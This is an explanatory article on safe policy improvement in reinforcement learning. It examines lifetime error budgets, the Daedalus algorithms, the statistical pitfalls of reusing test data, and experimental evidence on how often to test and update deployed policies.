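# How often to test and how far to change a policy under a lifetime safety guarantee

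## What does a lifetime safety guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system chooses actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its decision rule to collect more reward. Researchers usually train such systems in simulators, where mistakes harm no one. Once a system is in use, every new version of its decision rule affects real customers or patients, and a new version can be worse than the old one. Safe policy improvement is the study of how to make such changes while keeping the chance of a bad one below a limit that the operator sets in advance. A lifetime safety guarantee applies that limit to all the versions the system will ever use, taken together.

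Our example is a website that learns which advertisement to show. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) built a simulator of such a site from the records of a large company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each visit, the site has ten numbers describing the visitor and picks one of two groups of advertisements. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For example, it might show one kind of visitor group A with probability 0.7 and group B with probability 0.3. A *trajectory* is the record of one complete episode, which here is up to ten visits to the site by one user. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, which Thomas rescales to lie between 0 and 1, so a user who clicks once in ten visits produces a return of 0.1. The *performance* of a policy is its expected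 return, which in this example equals the click rate per visit. A policy that picks the group by coin toss has a performance of 0.0027. Thomas's initial policy reaches 0.0043, and an ordinary learning algorithm found one that reaches 0.0050.

The *performance floor* is the level below which a policy counts as unsafe. Operators often set it at the initial policy's performance. Here, "unsafe" means only that a policy gets fewer than 4.3 clicks per thousand visits. A policy that gets enough clicks through misleading advertisements would count as safe, unless the reward accounted for that harm.

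### Judging a policy that has never run

A *candidate policy* is a new policy put forward for a safety test. The company wants to know how well it performs before using it on anyone, but only has trajectories produced by the running policy. Averaging their returns would measure the running policy's performance, so the company first multiplies each return by the trajectory's *importance weight*, which is the trajectory's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

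Suppose the running policy shows each group half the time and the candidate shows group A with probability 0.8. A user who saw A, A and B then has the weight (0.8/0.5) × (0.8/0.5) × (0.2/0.5) = 1.024. Given the same advertisements, this user is equally likely to click or come back under either policy, so those probabilities cancel from the ratio and the company doesn't need a model of its users.

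Multiplying each return by its weight gives an estimate that is right on average:

Σ Pr(trajectory | running) × [Pr(trajectory | candidate) / Pr(trajectory | running)] × return = Σ Pr(trajectory | candidate) × return

The right-hand side is the candidate's performance. The equation holds as long as the running policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. If it never takes some of those actions, the estimate is too low on average, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proved in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, but an error in that direction is harmless for a safety test.

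Being right on average is not enough, though. A user who saw group A on all ten visits has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, while one who saw group B ten times has a weight of about 0.0001. A few heavily weighted users who happened to click can pull the average well above the truth. The company therefore needs a *lower confidence bound*: a number computed from the data by a method that overshoots the true performance with probability at most δ. The simplest such method, Hoeffding's inequality, takes the average of n weighted returns and subtracts a penalty:

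lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here b is the largest value a weighted return could take. With b = 110, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 users, the penalty is about 0.43, which is far too large to be useful when the performances are near 0.005. Thomas and two co-authors avoided this by capping every weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid, and its penalty depends on the cap instead of on b. Even with capping, they needed two million trajectories to establish at 95% confidence that a new policy beat the old one on advertising data from another company, with up to twenty visits per user. The dissertation's refined version did better, producing a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 from 100,000 simulated users for a candidate whose true performance was 0.00496.

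A *safety test* compares such a bound with the floor. If the bound is at or above the floor, the candidate passes and may replace the running policy. Otherwise the running policy stays. With a floor of 0.00432, the candidate just described passes.

The company must not test a candidate on the same trajectories it used to choose that candidate, just as a scientist should not test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a fifth of the trajectories to choose the candidate and the rest to test it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same procedure to language models.

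### The promise about one test

The *per-test error*, δ, is the largest allowed probability that one test passes an unsafe policy. A δ of 0.05 does not imply that a policy which has passed is safe with probability 95%, and Thomas warns against this inference.

Suppose the website's engineers propose a thousand candidate policies, each with its own test, and all of them are below the floor. The tests may still pass fifty of them on average. Every policy that passes is then unsafe, even though no test has exceeded its permitted error. The value of δ limits how often unsafe candidates pass, but the share of deployed policies that are safe also depends on the quality of the candidates, which δ doesn't measure.

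An algorithm can also keep this promise by rejecting every candidate policy, because it then never deploys an unsafe one. So the guarantee is useful only with evidence that good candidates pass reasonably often.

### The promise about a lifetime

The *lifetime budget*, Δ, is the largest allowed probability that any unsafe policy is ever deployed. To connect it with δ, count the failures over k tests, where a failure is a test that passes an unsafe policy. If there is any failure at all, the count is at least 1. The probability of at least one failure therefore cannot be larger than the expected count, and the expected count is the sum of the separate probabilities:

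Pr(at least one failure) ≤ Pr(failure in test 1) + … + Pr(failure in test k) ≤ kδ

This is the *union bound*, which holds even if the tests are not independent. That matters here because the outcome of one test affects which policy runs next, and therefore what data the next test gets.

After twenty tests at δ = 0.05, the bound kδ equals 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1. In the advertising example, Thomas sets the *batch size* β, the number of trajectories gathered between tests, to 25,000. That is about a week of data for a small company, so twenty tests take twenty weeks. Thomas and colleagues point out that many firms retrain their advertising policies every day. A firm that also tested daily would reach twenty tests in twenty days.

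An empty guarantee does not mean that failure is certain. If the tests were independent and each failed with probability exactly 0.05, the chance of at least one failure in twenty would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) leaves open whether this smaller figure is a valid limit for repeated tests of this kind, because the tests depend on shared data for choosing candidates. The same note corrects the 2015 paper's lifetime bound from 2δ to kδ. In practice the risk may be much lower still, because a bound that overshoots does harm only when the candidate is unsafe and passes, as *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) observes. A team that proposes only safe candidates will never deploy an unsafe one. But the team cannot know beforehand that all its candidates are safe, and a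 guarantee that relied on this would assume what it is supposed to establish.

The solution is to fix Δ first and divide it among the tests. For twenty tests and Δ = 0.05, equal shares give δ = 0.0025 each. When nobody knows how many tests there will be, the shares have to shrink so that their sum stays within the budget Δ however long the system runs. Tangri and Calliess's simplest scheme gives the first test 1/2 of the budget, the next 1/6, the next 1/12, and test number j gets 1/(j(j+1)). These fractions add up to 1, since each equals 1/j − 1/(j+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. By the twentieth test, the share of a 0.05 budget is about 0.00012, and a smaller δ lowers the bound computed from the same data. Budgets with a finite sum are common. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) uses one for successive revisions of formal specifications, and *SGM* (2025) uses one for programs that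 modify themselves.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the company must either know that the initial policy is safe or test it, because that policy is deployed too. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allow a separate risk of 0.025 for the initial policy and 0.075 for all later policies combined, so the total risk is at most 0.10. Second, future users must behave like past ones. If tastes shift between the week the data is collected and the week the policy is deployed, the stated probabilities are only approximate, however carefully the company divides the allowed risk.

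### Fixed and rising floors

So far the floor has been set by the initial policy's performance. Suppose the website's performance has risen from 0.0043 to 0.0050, and a new candidate policy has a performance of 0.0044. The candidate is above the floor, so it counts as safe and may well pass the test. Switching to it would lose most of the site's gain without breaching the lifetime guarantee.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this situation for diagnostic software. When proposed models alternately improved and deteriorated, a rule that compared each one with the initial model did about as badly as approving everything, and the quality of the approved models swung widely.

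The alternative is a floor that rises with the running policy. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a candidate replaces the current driving policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) likewise calls an update unsafe if the new policy is worse than the one it replaces, but it limits the expected number of unsafe updates instead of the probability of any. By the counting argument above, a limit of 0.05 on the expected number also keeps the probability of any unsafe update at or below 0.05, but a limit of 2 would not usefully limit that probability. Under a rising floor, every loss is a violation, so small losses cannot add up unnoticed. *SGM* combines this floor with a lifetime budget and some further conditions, including a fixed objective, to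 ensure that, with high probability, the running version never gets worse.

Comparing each candidate with the running policy makes tests harder to pass. If a site's running policy performs at 0.0050 and a candidate's true performance is 0.0051, the candidate has a margin of 0.0008 over the original floor of 0.0043 but only 0.0001 over the running policy. In Hoeffding's formula, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, so a margin eight times smaller requires 64 times as much data. The new floor is also less certain, because a company may have years of records on its initial policy but only a few weeks on the current one. The driving method compares the candidate's lower bound with a plain estimate of the current policy's performance, and its δ does not cover the error in that estimate.

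A rising floor also protects only if it never drops. Regulators and engineers often accept a candidate that is slightly worse than the current version, as long as the loss stays within a small margin. If the website tolerated a loss of 0.0001 at each change, eight changes could take it from 0.0050 to 0.0042, below where it started. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, each proposed model lost a little on one of two measures of accuracy and gained half as much on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. The rule that compared each proposal with the latest approved model let both measures fall well below their starting values. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

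### Two choices and a delay

The operator of such a system chooses two main settings. The first is the batch size, β. If N trajectories arrive over the system's life in equal batches, the *number of tests* is k = N/β. The Daedalus algorithm, which Thomas and colleagues designed to repeat the safety test indefinitely, leaves the choice of β to the user. The second setting is the *step*, which is how far a candidate policy departs from the one now running.

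These choices constrain each other, and both affect how long users wait for a better policy. Small batches can deliver improvements sooner, but they require more tests, each with a smaller share of Δ and fewer trajectories, and every update is another chance to deploy a worse policy, as Zhou and colleagues stress. Large batches give tight bounds but leave an outdated policy in use for weeks. A large step offers more improvement per test passed, but it spreads out the importance weights and so needs a larger batch. With a small step, the weights stay close to 1. If the candidate in the earlier example showed group A with probability 0.55 instead of 0.8, the largest weight over ten visits would fall from 110 to 2.6. But the gain from such a small change may be too small to detect above the floor, and a site that takes only small steps needs many tests to improve much.

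## How does the Daedalus algorithm repeat its safety test?

Thomas and colleagues built Daedalus by placing their safety test inside a loop that never ends. The name comes from the craftsman in Greek myth who urged his son Icarus to fly with caution. The operator supplies an initial policy, a floor, a per-test error δ and a batch size β. Daedalus maintains a list of approved policies, which at first holds only the initial policy, and two collections of trajectories, a training set and a test set, which start empty. Each round of the loop has five steps:

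1. Estimate the performance of every approved policy from the training set, and run the one with the highest estimate for β trajectories.
2. Put a fifth of the new trajectories in the training set and the rest in the test set.
3. Choose one candidate policy, using only the training set.
4. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set, and compare it with the floor.
5. If the candidate passes, and its estimated performance is also higher than that of every approved policy, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise, start the next round with the list and both sets as they are.

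On the advertising website, with β = 25,000, Daedalus puts 5,000 trajectories from the first round in the training set and 20,000 in the test set. If the first candidate fails, the second round increases the sets to 10,000 and 40,000, so the second candidate is tested on more data. If that candidate passes and has the highest estimate, the site switches to it and Daedalus discards the 40,000 test trajectories. The third test then uses 20,000 new ones, all from the new policy. Daedalus keeps all the training trajectories, so the training set now has 15,000.

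A candidate can pass the safety test and still not run, because of the second condition in step 5. That condition gives some protection against replacing a policy that performs at 0.0050 with a safe but worse one at 0.0044, but it compares plain estimates, so the protection isn't guaranteed. Daedalus also repeats step 1 in every round with more training data, so the site can return to an older approved policy without a new test. No step removes a policy from the list, so if an unsafe policy gets onto it, the site will run that policy for as long as its estimate is the highest.

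### Choosing the candidate

The policy with the highest estimated performance is often a poor candidate, because its lower bound may be too low to pass the safety test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to estimate the performance of each policy they consider and to predict the lower bound it would get from a test set of the size now available. A policy's score is its estimated performance if the predicted bound reaches the floor, and the predicted bound otherwise. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.

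Suppose the floor is 0.0043. One policy has an estimated performance of 0.0052, but its predicted bound of 0.0041 is below the floor, so it scores 0.0041. Another has an estimate of 0.0048 and a predicted bound of 0.0044, which is above the floor, so it scores 0.0048 and becomes the candidate. With a larger test set, the first policy's predicted bound might rise to 0.0044. It would then score 0.0052 and become the candidate instead. A series of failed tests enlarges the test set, so it can lead Daedalus to select policies with higher estimates whose predicted bounds were previously too low.

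These predictions are often too optimistic when the training set is small. The search then finds a policy that looks excellent on a few thousand trajectories and fails on the rest. To counter this, one version of Daedalus limits how far candidates may depart from the initial policy until one passes the safety test. Even so, Thomas notes that preliminary tests suggested candidates often fail after being predicted to pass.

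### Why test only one candidate?

If the company tested two unsafe candidates on the same data and adopted either one that passed, the union bound would guarantee only that its chance of error was at most 2δ. This is the *multiple comparisons problem*, and it gets far worse when the search covers thousands of policies. Thomas tried the simplest design, which uses all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound and then compares that same bound with the floor. In preliminary experiments, its error rates were well above the permitted level.

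Daedalus avoids the problem within a round by fixing the candidate policy before it uses the test set. It then tests only that policy, however many the search considered. The guarantee therefore holds for any search method, even a bad one, as long as the method uses only the training set.

The drawback is that Daedalus uses only a fifth of the data to choose the candidate and tests only one policy per round. Thomas suggests, as future work, testing several candidates with an equal share of δ each. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, test several candidates per round in a different way and run all that pass. Their correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the policies that pass. If twenty policies pass at a rate of 5%, one of them may be unsafe on average. This is a weaker guarantee than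 a 5% limit on the chance of approving any unsafe policy.

### What the guarantee covers

Daedalus guarantees that the probability of adding a policy below the floor to its list in any single round is at most δ. This holds strictly only if the lower bound comes from a *concentration inequality*, a formula such as Hoeffding's that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Daedalus can also use Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Both give tighter bounds but rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call those versions "semi-safe".

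Over k rounds, the probability of adding at least one unsafe policy is at most min(1, kδ). The dissertation gives this formula, as does *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of strategic recommendation systems at Adobe. The 2015 conference paper has min(1, 2δ) instead, a misprint that Thomas later corrected.

Thomas correctly adds that the limit of δ still applies to the last of the k rounds, but the operator can infer little from this about the policy now in use. The policy running after round 100 may have joined the list in round 7, and Daedalus chose it from all the policies that passed the test in any of the 100 rounds. To limit the chance that it is unsafe, the operator has to count the possible errors in all those rounds.

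### Why the authors advise small batches

If the application does not already fix β, Thomas and colleagues advise making it as small as possible, provided that Daedalus can finish its computation in the time available. Ideally, they write, β would be 1. Theocharous and colleagues repeat both points. (Read literally, the published procedure would not work with β = 1. It rounds the training share up to a whole number, so the only new trajectory would always go to the training set and the test set would stay empty.)

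The advice to test often makes sense if the guarantee covers each round separately. Suppose 100,000 users visit the website. With β = 25,000 the company runs four tests, and with β = 1,000 it runs a hundred. The second schedule includes all four of the original test points and 96 others, so a good candidate can pass weeks earlier. After a failed test, the trajectories stay in the test set for the next attempt, so no data is wasted. The limit on each round's chance of error is still 0.05. The only drawback is the extra computing time, which can be considerable because every round searches the space of policies again, and the bootstrap version resamples the data 2,000 times for each policy it considers.

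Over the lifetime, four tests at δ = 0.05 give a bound of 0.20, while a hundred tests give no guarantee.

Now suppose the company fixes a lifetime budget of Δ = 0.05 and divides it equally. The per-test error becomes

δ = Δ/k = Δβ/N

which is 0.0125 for four tests and 0.0005 for a hundred. In Hoeffding's formula, the data needed for a given penalty grow in proportion to ln(1/δ), so each of the hundred tests needs about 1.7 times as much data as each of the four to get an equally tight bound. The first of the hundred has only 800 test trajectories and almost no chance of passing, yet it uses up as much of the budget as any other. The company now has a reason to wait until a candidate has a fair chance.

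In Dejavu, the algorithm of Tangri and Calliess, a test that promotes a candidate can pass its share of the fixed error budget to the next test. This is valid because Δ limits the probability of at least one unsafe deployment. If the promoted policy is safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the failure has already happened, and a second one would not increase the probability that Δ limits. Under one of their schedules, the error allowed to each test during an unbroken run of promotions settles at about 65% of the whole budget instead of shrinking towards zero. The budget is therefore used up mainly by tests that do not promote a candidate, and a small β produces many of them.

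### Keeping test data after a failure

Thomas and colleagues say that the test sets in Daedalus are always of size β, or more exactly four fifths of β, but their step-by-step procedure empties the test set only when a new policy joins the list. The set therefore grows after every failure, and the next candidate is tested on some of the same trajectories as the last one.

Repeating the test looks like a familiar mistake. Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size does not depend on the data. If a company tests at 20,000 trajectories and tries again at 40,000 because the first test failed, its sample size depends on the data, so it cannot claim an error probability of δ for the two tests together.

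As long as the initial policy keeps running, the site can claim that its chance of adopting an unsafe policy is at most 2δ over two tests, and more generally kδ over k tests. Until a test passes, all the data come from the initial policy, whatever the test set contains, and the candidates depend only on the training set. Someone with only the training data could therefore list in advance which candidate will be tested in each round if all earlier tests fail, and on how many trajectories (40,000 for the second and 60,000 for the third). Because each candidate is chosen without the test data and each sample size is fixed in advance, each test wrongly passes with probability at most δ. The site can adopt an unsafe policy within k rounds only if at least one of the k planned tests wrongly passes. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most kδ, even though the tests share data.

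After a success, Daedalus empties the test set and the same argument applies again. Combining several of these stretches takes more care because the length of each depends on test results, and Thomas states the kδ bound for the whole run without addressing this complication. An operator can avoid it by emptying the test set after every round, whether the test passes or fails. Each test then uses only trajectories that no earlier decision depended on, and kδ follows directly. But the data from failed tests are lost, and small batches are then no longer harmless.

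### Daedalus2 never clears its test set

In a variant called Daedalus2, Thomas and colleagues delete the instruction that empties the test set after a success. They also use both the training and test sets, instead of the training set alone, to estimate which approved policy performs best. The conference paper gives the wrong line number for the deletion, but Theocharous and colleagues give the right one.

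Old test data can therefore influence the choice of a candidate and then be used to test it. Suppose that, by luck, the first test set contains unusually many users who clicked on advertisements from group A. A candidate that favours group A passes, and the site starts to run it. The next batch of training data comes from this policy, so most of the users in it saw group A. The search uses these data to pick a second candidate that also favours group A. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the first test set, where the same lucky clicks count in its favour again.

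This breaks the proof, because a weighted return is right on average only if the choice of candidate did not depend on that trajectory. If it did, the average may be too high, and the lower bound may exceed the candidate's true performance more often than δ allows.

Thomas argues that the influence is small because a test set affects later candidates mainly through one yes-or-no result. That result determines which policy runs next, which affects only the new training data. The argument is plausible, but the influence can be large in the worst case. After one test there are two possible histories, pass and fail. The second candidate's test is valid within each history, so the union bound gives an error of at most 2δ. Every further test doubles the number of histories. By the tenth test the same reasoning gives a useless bound of 512δ, and even that leaves out the extra influence from using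 test data to rank the approved policies. The true error is probably far lower, because the search isn't designed to exploit the old test data, but this is a judgement about typical behaviour that no theorem supports.

Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2 because its tests have more data. If the website adopts a new policy in each of its first three rounds, Daedalus runs its fourth test on 20,000 trajectories, while Daedalus2 uses 80,000. Four times the data halves Hoeffding's penalty. The real gain may be smaller, since the older trajectories come from policies that differ more from the current candidate, which makes their importance weights more spread out.

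Their other reason is that concentration inequalities are so conservative that they should more than offset the bias. One of their simulations supports this. They drew between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution resembling that of weighted returns, computed a 95% lower bound on the mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The bound from the concentration inequality never exceeded the true mean, though it was allowed to do so 5% of the time. The bootstrap bound exceeded it about 5% of the time, and slightly more often in a larger version of the simulation in Thomas's dissertation. The argument is therefore reasonable for Daedalus2 with a concentration inequality, but the bootstrap, which needs the least data, has no extra margin to offset the bias.

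Daedalus2 is as safe as Daedalus until the first change of policy, because every trajectory up to then comes from the initial policy. A company that plans only one update can therefore keep all its test data without losing any safety.

Later researchers have followed the recommendation. The baseline algorithm of Cohen and colleagues closely resembles Daedalus2, and their own method also keeps all its test data and guarantees an error of at most δ per round. In addition, they compute the floor from the same trajectories they use to test the candidate, so that the floor rises as the policies improve.

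A proof can still hold after some reuse of data if the algorithm limits how strongly its choice of candidate depends on those data. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single dataset. It adds random noise when selecting policies, so that no one person's record has much effect on the selection, and widens the confidence bounds to cover the influence that remains. It can then use every record both to choose a policy and to test it. On data from a technology company that was deciding which users should get text messages, the method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than the alternatives, which included splitting the data as Daedalus does. It requires a finite list of policies fixed in advance and treats each user as a single decision, whereas Daedalus searches a continuous range of policies over many visits. It also does not cover repeated rounds in which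 each test determines what data the next one will have.

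## What have experiments shown about update frequency?

In 2015 Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2, the variant that keeps all its test data, on three simulated problems. The first is a gridworld, a four-by-four board on which the system has ten moves to get from the top left corner to the bottom right and loses a point for each move. The second is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The third is a website that chooses advertisements, simulated from a Fortune 20 company's data. Returns in all three lie between 0 and 1.

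The floor was always the estimated performance of the initial policy, and δ was 0.05 for each test. Thomas and his co-authors tried three kinds of lower bound: the concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap. They tried each with and without the limit on how far early candidates may depart from the initial policy, making six versions. They ran every version 100 times on the gridworld, 100 times on Mountain Car and only 10 times on the website.

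The batch size β was 100 on the gridworld and 50 on Mountain Car. On the website it started at 50 and rose to 100 and then 500 as data accumulated. In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the experiments with a much longer advertising run, which had a β of 25,000 and 100,000 users.

The bootstrap versions improved fastest, in some cases with only 50 trajectories. The concentration inequality versions needed the most data, and the t-test versions fell in between. Even the slowest versions were practical by the standards of the time. Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm that in theory also improves steadily, would have needed more than 1,400 trajectories, the length of a whole gridworld run, to change the policy once.

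### Four small batches against one large one

On Mountain Car, more chances to update the policy led to higher returns from the same number of trajectories. When the system gathered all 200 trajectories with the initial policy, chose one candidate and tested it once, the resulting policy had an average return of about 0.6. Daedalus2 gathered 200 trajectories in four batches of 50, with a possible update after each, and reached between 0.7 and 0.86. These figures cover only the t-test and the bootstrap. Thomas found the same pattern on the gridworld at 700 trajectories.

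This in effect compares β = 200 with β = 50, the closest these experiments come to testing update frequency. By the end, both methods had 40 trajectories for choosing a candidate and 160 for testing it, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Daedalus2 could switch policies during the run, and a better policy produces data that are more informative about even better ones. It also had several chances to pass. If a single update fails its test, the initial policy stays in place, and such failures lower the average, which was 0.6.

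However, the two methods had different guarantees. The limit on the chance of error was 0.05 for the single update and 0.20 for the four tests together. To match the single update's guarantee, each of the four tests would need δ = 0.0125. In the t-test, the multiplier on the standard error would then rise from about 1.65 to 2.24, making the penalty more than a third larger. Some candidates that passed would have failed, and Daedalus2 would have lost part of its lead. It would probably have kept some, since the bootstrap versions needed so little data, but we can't tell how much from the published comparison.

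With the concentration inequality, small early batches were close to useless. A single update from 50 Mountain Car trajectories never changed the policy in 100 runs. The formula shows why. With m test trajectories, this bound subtracts at least

7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

from the average of the capped returns, plus a further term for their spread. Fifty trajectories leave m = 40 for the test, and the penalty is then at least 0.22 on a scale that only goes up to 1. With m = 160 the minimum falls to about 0.05. So the first test of a run with β = 50 had almost no chance of passing, and under a fixed lifetime budget it would have used up its share for nothing. Thomas and colleagues did get improvements from this bound with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when they limited how far the candidate could depart from the initial policy.

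### Measured errors and the lifetime bound

The runs were long enough for the lifetime bound kδ to become very weak:

| Run | Batch size (β) | Trajectories | Tests (k) | kδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 1,400 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 900 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Website (dissertation) | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 0.20 |

The guarantee for the Mountain Car runs was therefore only that the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy was at most 90%. For the shorter website run in the conference paper, the number of tests, k, depends on when β rose. The run covered 3,000 users, so k was between 6 and 60. From the twentieth test onwards, the bound kδ is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

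The measured error rates were far lower. Thomas and colleagues found no errors on the gridworld or the website, and on Mountain Car the rate was below 0.6% for all six versions. The Mountain Car figure almost certainly counts individual tests, because each version had 100 runs and an error in even one run would give a rate of 1%. Each run had 18 tests, which makes 1,800 tests per version, and 0.6% of those is about 11. So at most about one Mountain Car run in ten approved an unsafe policy, while the promised limit was nine in ten.

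No errors occurred in the website experiment's ten runs per version, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true risk of up to 26% per run. For the gridworld, with 100 runs, the corresponding upper limit is 3%.

The starting points also made errors unlikely. The initial gridworld policy had a return of only 0.22, so a reasonable search would mostly propose policies well above the floor. A company whose policy is already close to the best available would have many more candidates near the floor. Because the floor was fixed, a later change that lowered performance but kept it above the floor did not count as an error. The low error rates are good evidence that Daedalus2 is safe when there is a lot of room for improvement, but much weaker evidence that it is safe later, when most of the tests take place.

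### How the researchers chose β

Thomas and colleagues state that they did not tune β and set it only to limit the running time. For the same reason, they raised β during each run on the website, so that the plot could extend far enough to show the first improvements from the concentration inequality. In his dissertation, Thomas instead set β to roughly the amount of data that might arrive between updates in practice.

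Neither study varied β while holding everything else constant. The experiments show that several updates can beat one, but not which frequency is best, so a company can't use them to decide whether to test its advertising policy daily, weekly or monthly.

The original experiments used δ = 0.05 for every test, however many tests there were. A simple controlled experiment would have run Daedalus2 on the 900 Mountain Car trajectories with β at 50, 150 and 450, dividing the same lifetime budget among the tests in each case. With Δ = 0.05, δ would be 0.0028 for each of the 18 tests at β = 50, 0.0083 for each of the 6 at β = 150, and 0.025 for each of the 2 at β = 450. The results would show whether the advantage of updating early outweighs the disadvantage of stricter tests.

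### More candidates from each batch

An operator who wants faster improvement can also test more candidates at the end of each interval without changing its length. Cohen and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a method they call Diverse Exploration. Each round, it produces one candidate from all the training data and several more from random resamples of that data. It tests them all and splits the next batch equally among those that pass. They compared this with the same procedure using one candidate per round.

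On a gridworld with an extra diagonal move, both methods gathered 40 trajectories per round. Averaged over 50 runs, Diverse Exploration was ahead from the seventh round onwards and finished with a return of 0.73, against 0.65 for the baseline. It took 16 rounds on average to approve an optimal policy, while the baseline took 22, a difference of 240 trajectories. The baseline never approved an optimal policy in 5 of the 50 runs. Diverse Exploration's total return over the whole experiment was about 12% higher than the baseline's on the gridworld, 5% higher on Mountain Car and 3% higher on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum.

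Cohen and his co-authors explain the gain through importance weights. These weights vary least for candidates close to the policy that collected the data, so when a system runs only one policy, near-copies of it pass most easily. Running several different policies gives other candidates a fairer chance, but they prove that it doesn't make the tests more precise overall. The average variance across candidates is the same as it would be, on average, if the system ran one of those policies picked at random. The benefit should shrink near the optimum, where good policies tend to be alike.

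The method improves the policy faster, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the false discovery rate. The measured error rates stayed well below 5%.

The rising floor is also less strict than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues set it at a lower confidence bound on the average return of all test trajectories so far, including those from the initial policy. If performance has risen steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, that average is about 0.5 and the floor is lower still. A candidate policy with an average return of 0.5 would therefore count as safe, even though it would lose half of the gain.

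This study did not vary batch size either, but it shows that β alone does not determine how fast a system improves. Two systems that test equally often can reach the same goal six rounds apart, depending on what they test and which policies gather the data.

### Stricter tests and fewer updates

The number of updates also depends on how many tests the policy passes. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (December 2024), researchers at Tongji University varied this directly. They trained a driving policy in a traffic simulator with the learning algorithm PPO, but let each new version take over only if it passed a safety test. The system gathered 39 drives between tests, used 13 for training and 26 for testing, and kept the data after a failed test.

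The researchers compared confidence levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 (δ = 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10). Higher confidence led to fewer policy changes and slower but steadier improvement. Since β stayed at 39 throughout, this is evidence about how strict a test should be, not how often to run one. It does suggest that frequent updates under a loose test bring some volatility along with faster improvement.

At the default confidence of 0.90, the tested system's final return was 44.7% higher than that of PPO without a test when a truck suddenly cut in 15 metres ahead, and 108.2% higher when a car 10 metres ahead braked hard. The tested system's return also rose fairly steadily during training, while plain PPO's fluctuated.

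The researchers describe this improvement as monotonic, meaning that performance never falls from one policy to the next, but the test does not guarantee that. With δ = 0.10, ten tests bring kδ to 1, and they take only 390 drives. The plain estimate that a candidate has to beat can also be wrong. If returns had a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate from 26 drives would typically be off by about 0.06, and an unlucky batch would lower it by about that much. The same unlucky drives would usually lower the candidate's estimate too, especially if the two policies are similar, so some of the error cancels. The study measured return, collisions, speed and lane changes, but not how often a worse policy passed, so the smooth curves are the only evidence that this was rare.

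### Monthly updates with a lifetime budget

In later work, Huang, Lin and colleagues (*InvEvolve*, 2026) trained a language model to propose candidate rules for restocking a warehouse, written as short programs. At each update, the system replays a proposed rule on recorded demand and compares its cost with that of a standard reference rule. It doesn't need importance weights because it can calculate what any rule would have ordered on those days and what that would have cost. A rule can be used only if the lower confidence bound on its saving exceeds an allowance for differences between past and future demand.

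Unlike the earlier experiments, this method comes with a guarantee for the whole sequence of updates. Each update has its own error budget, δₜ for update t. If the confidence bounds are valid and the allowance for changing demand is large enough, the probability that every rule put into use is at least as good as its reference rule is at least

1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

for T updates. A company that updates monthly for a year and wants a lifetime budget of 0.05 could give each update about 0.004.

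The error budget for one update, δₜ, also has to cover every comparison made during the search. A search with five standard rules, the current rule and 60 rounds can involve up to 125 comparisons. At δₜ = 0.05, under the formula that Huang and colleagues use, the margin of error for 125 comparisons is about 1.5 times as wide as for one.

The main experiments tested single updates at a fixed interval. In each of 30 simulated cases, the model used 100 days of demand data to choose a rule, which then ran for the next 30 days. The model's choice beat the best of five standard rules in 25 cases, compared with 13 for the same model before training, and the average saving in those 25 was 15.9%. On real supermarket data, with a year of history before each 30-day period, it won 20 of 30 cases and saved 9.2% in those. A rule can lose this comparison and still pass the safety test, which compares it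 with one reference chosen in advance and not with whichever standard rule turns out best. These results are good for one update, but each case ends after 30 days, so they do not test the summed budget or compare monthly updates with weekly or quarterly ones.

The proof also requires fresh data for each comparison, or a method that stays valid when earlier results influence later proposals. In the experiments, the model wrote, tested and revised its rules on the same stretch of history. Daedalus2 has the same problem with its old test data, but the problem may be worse here because the model receives detailed costs after each attempt instead of a single pass or fail.

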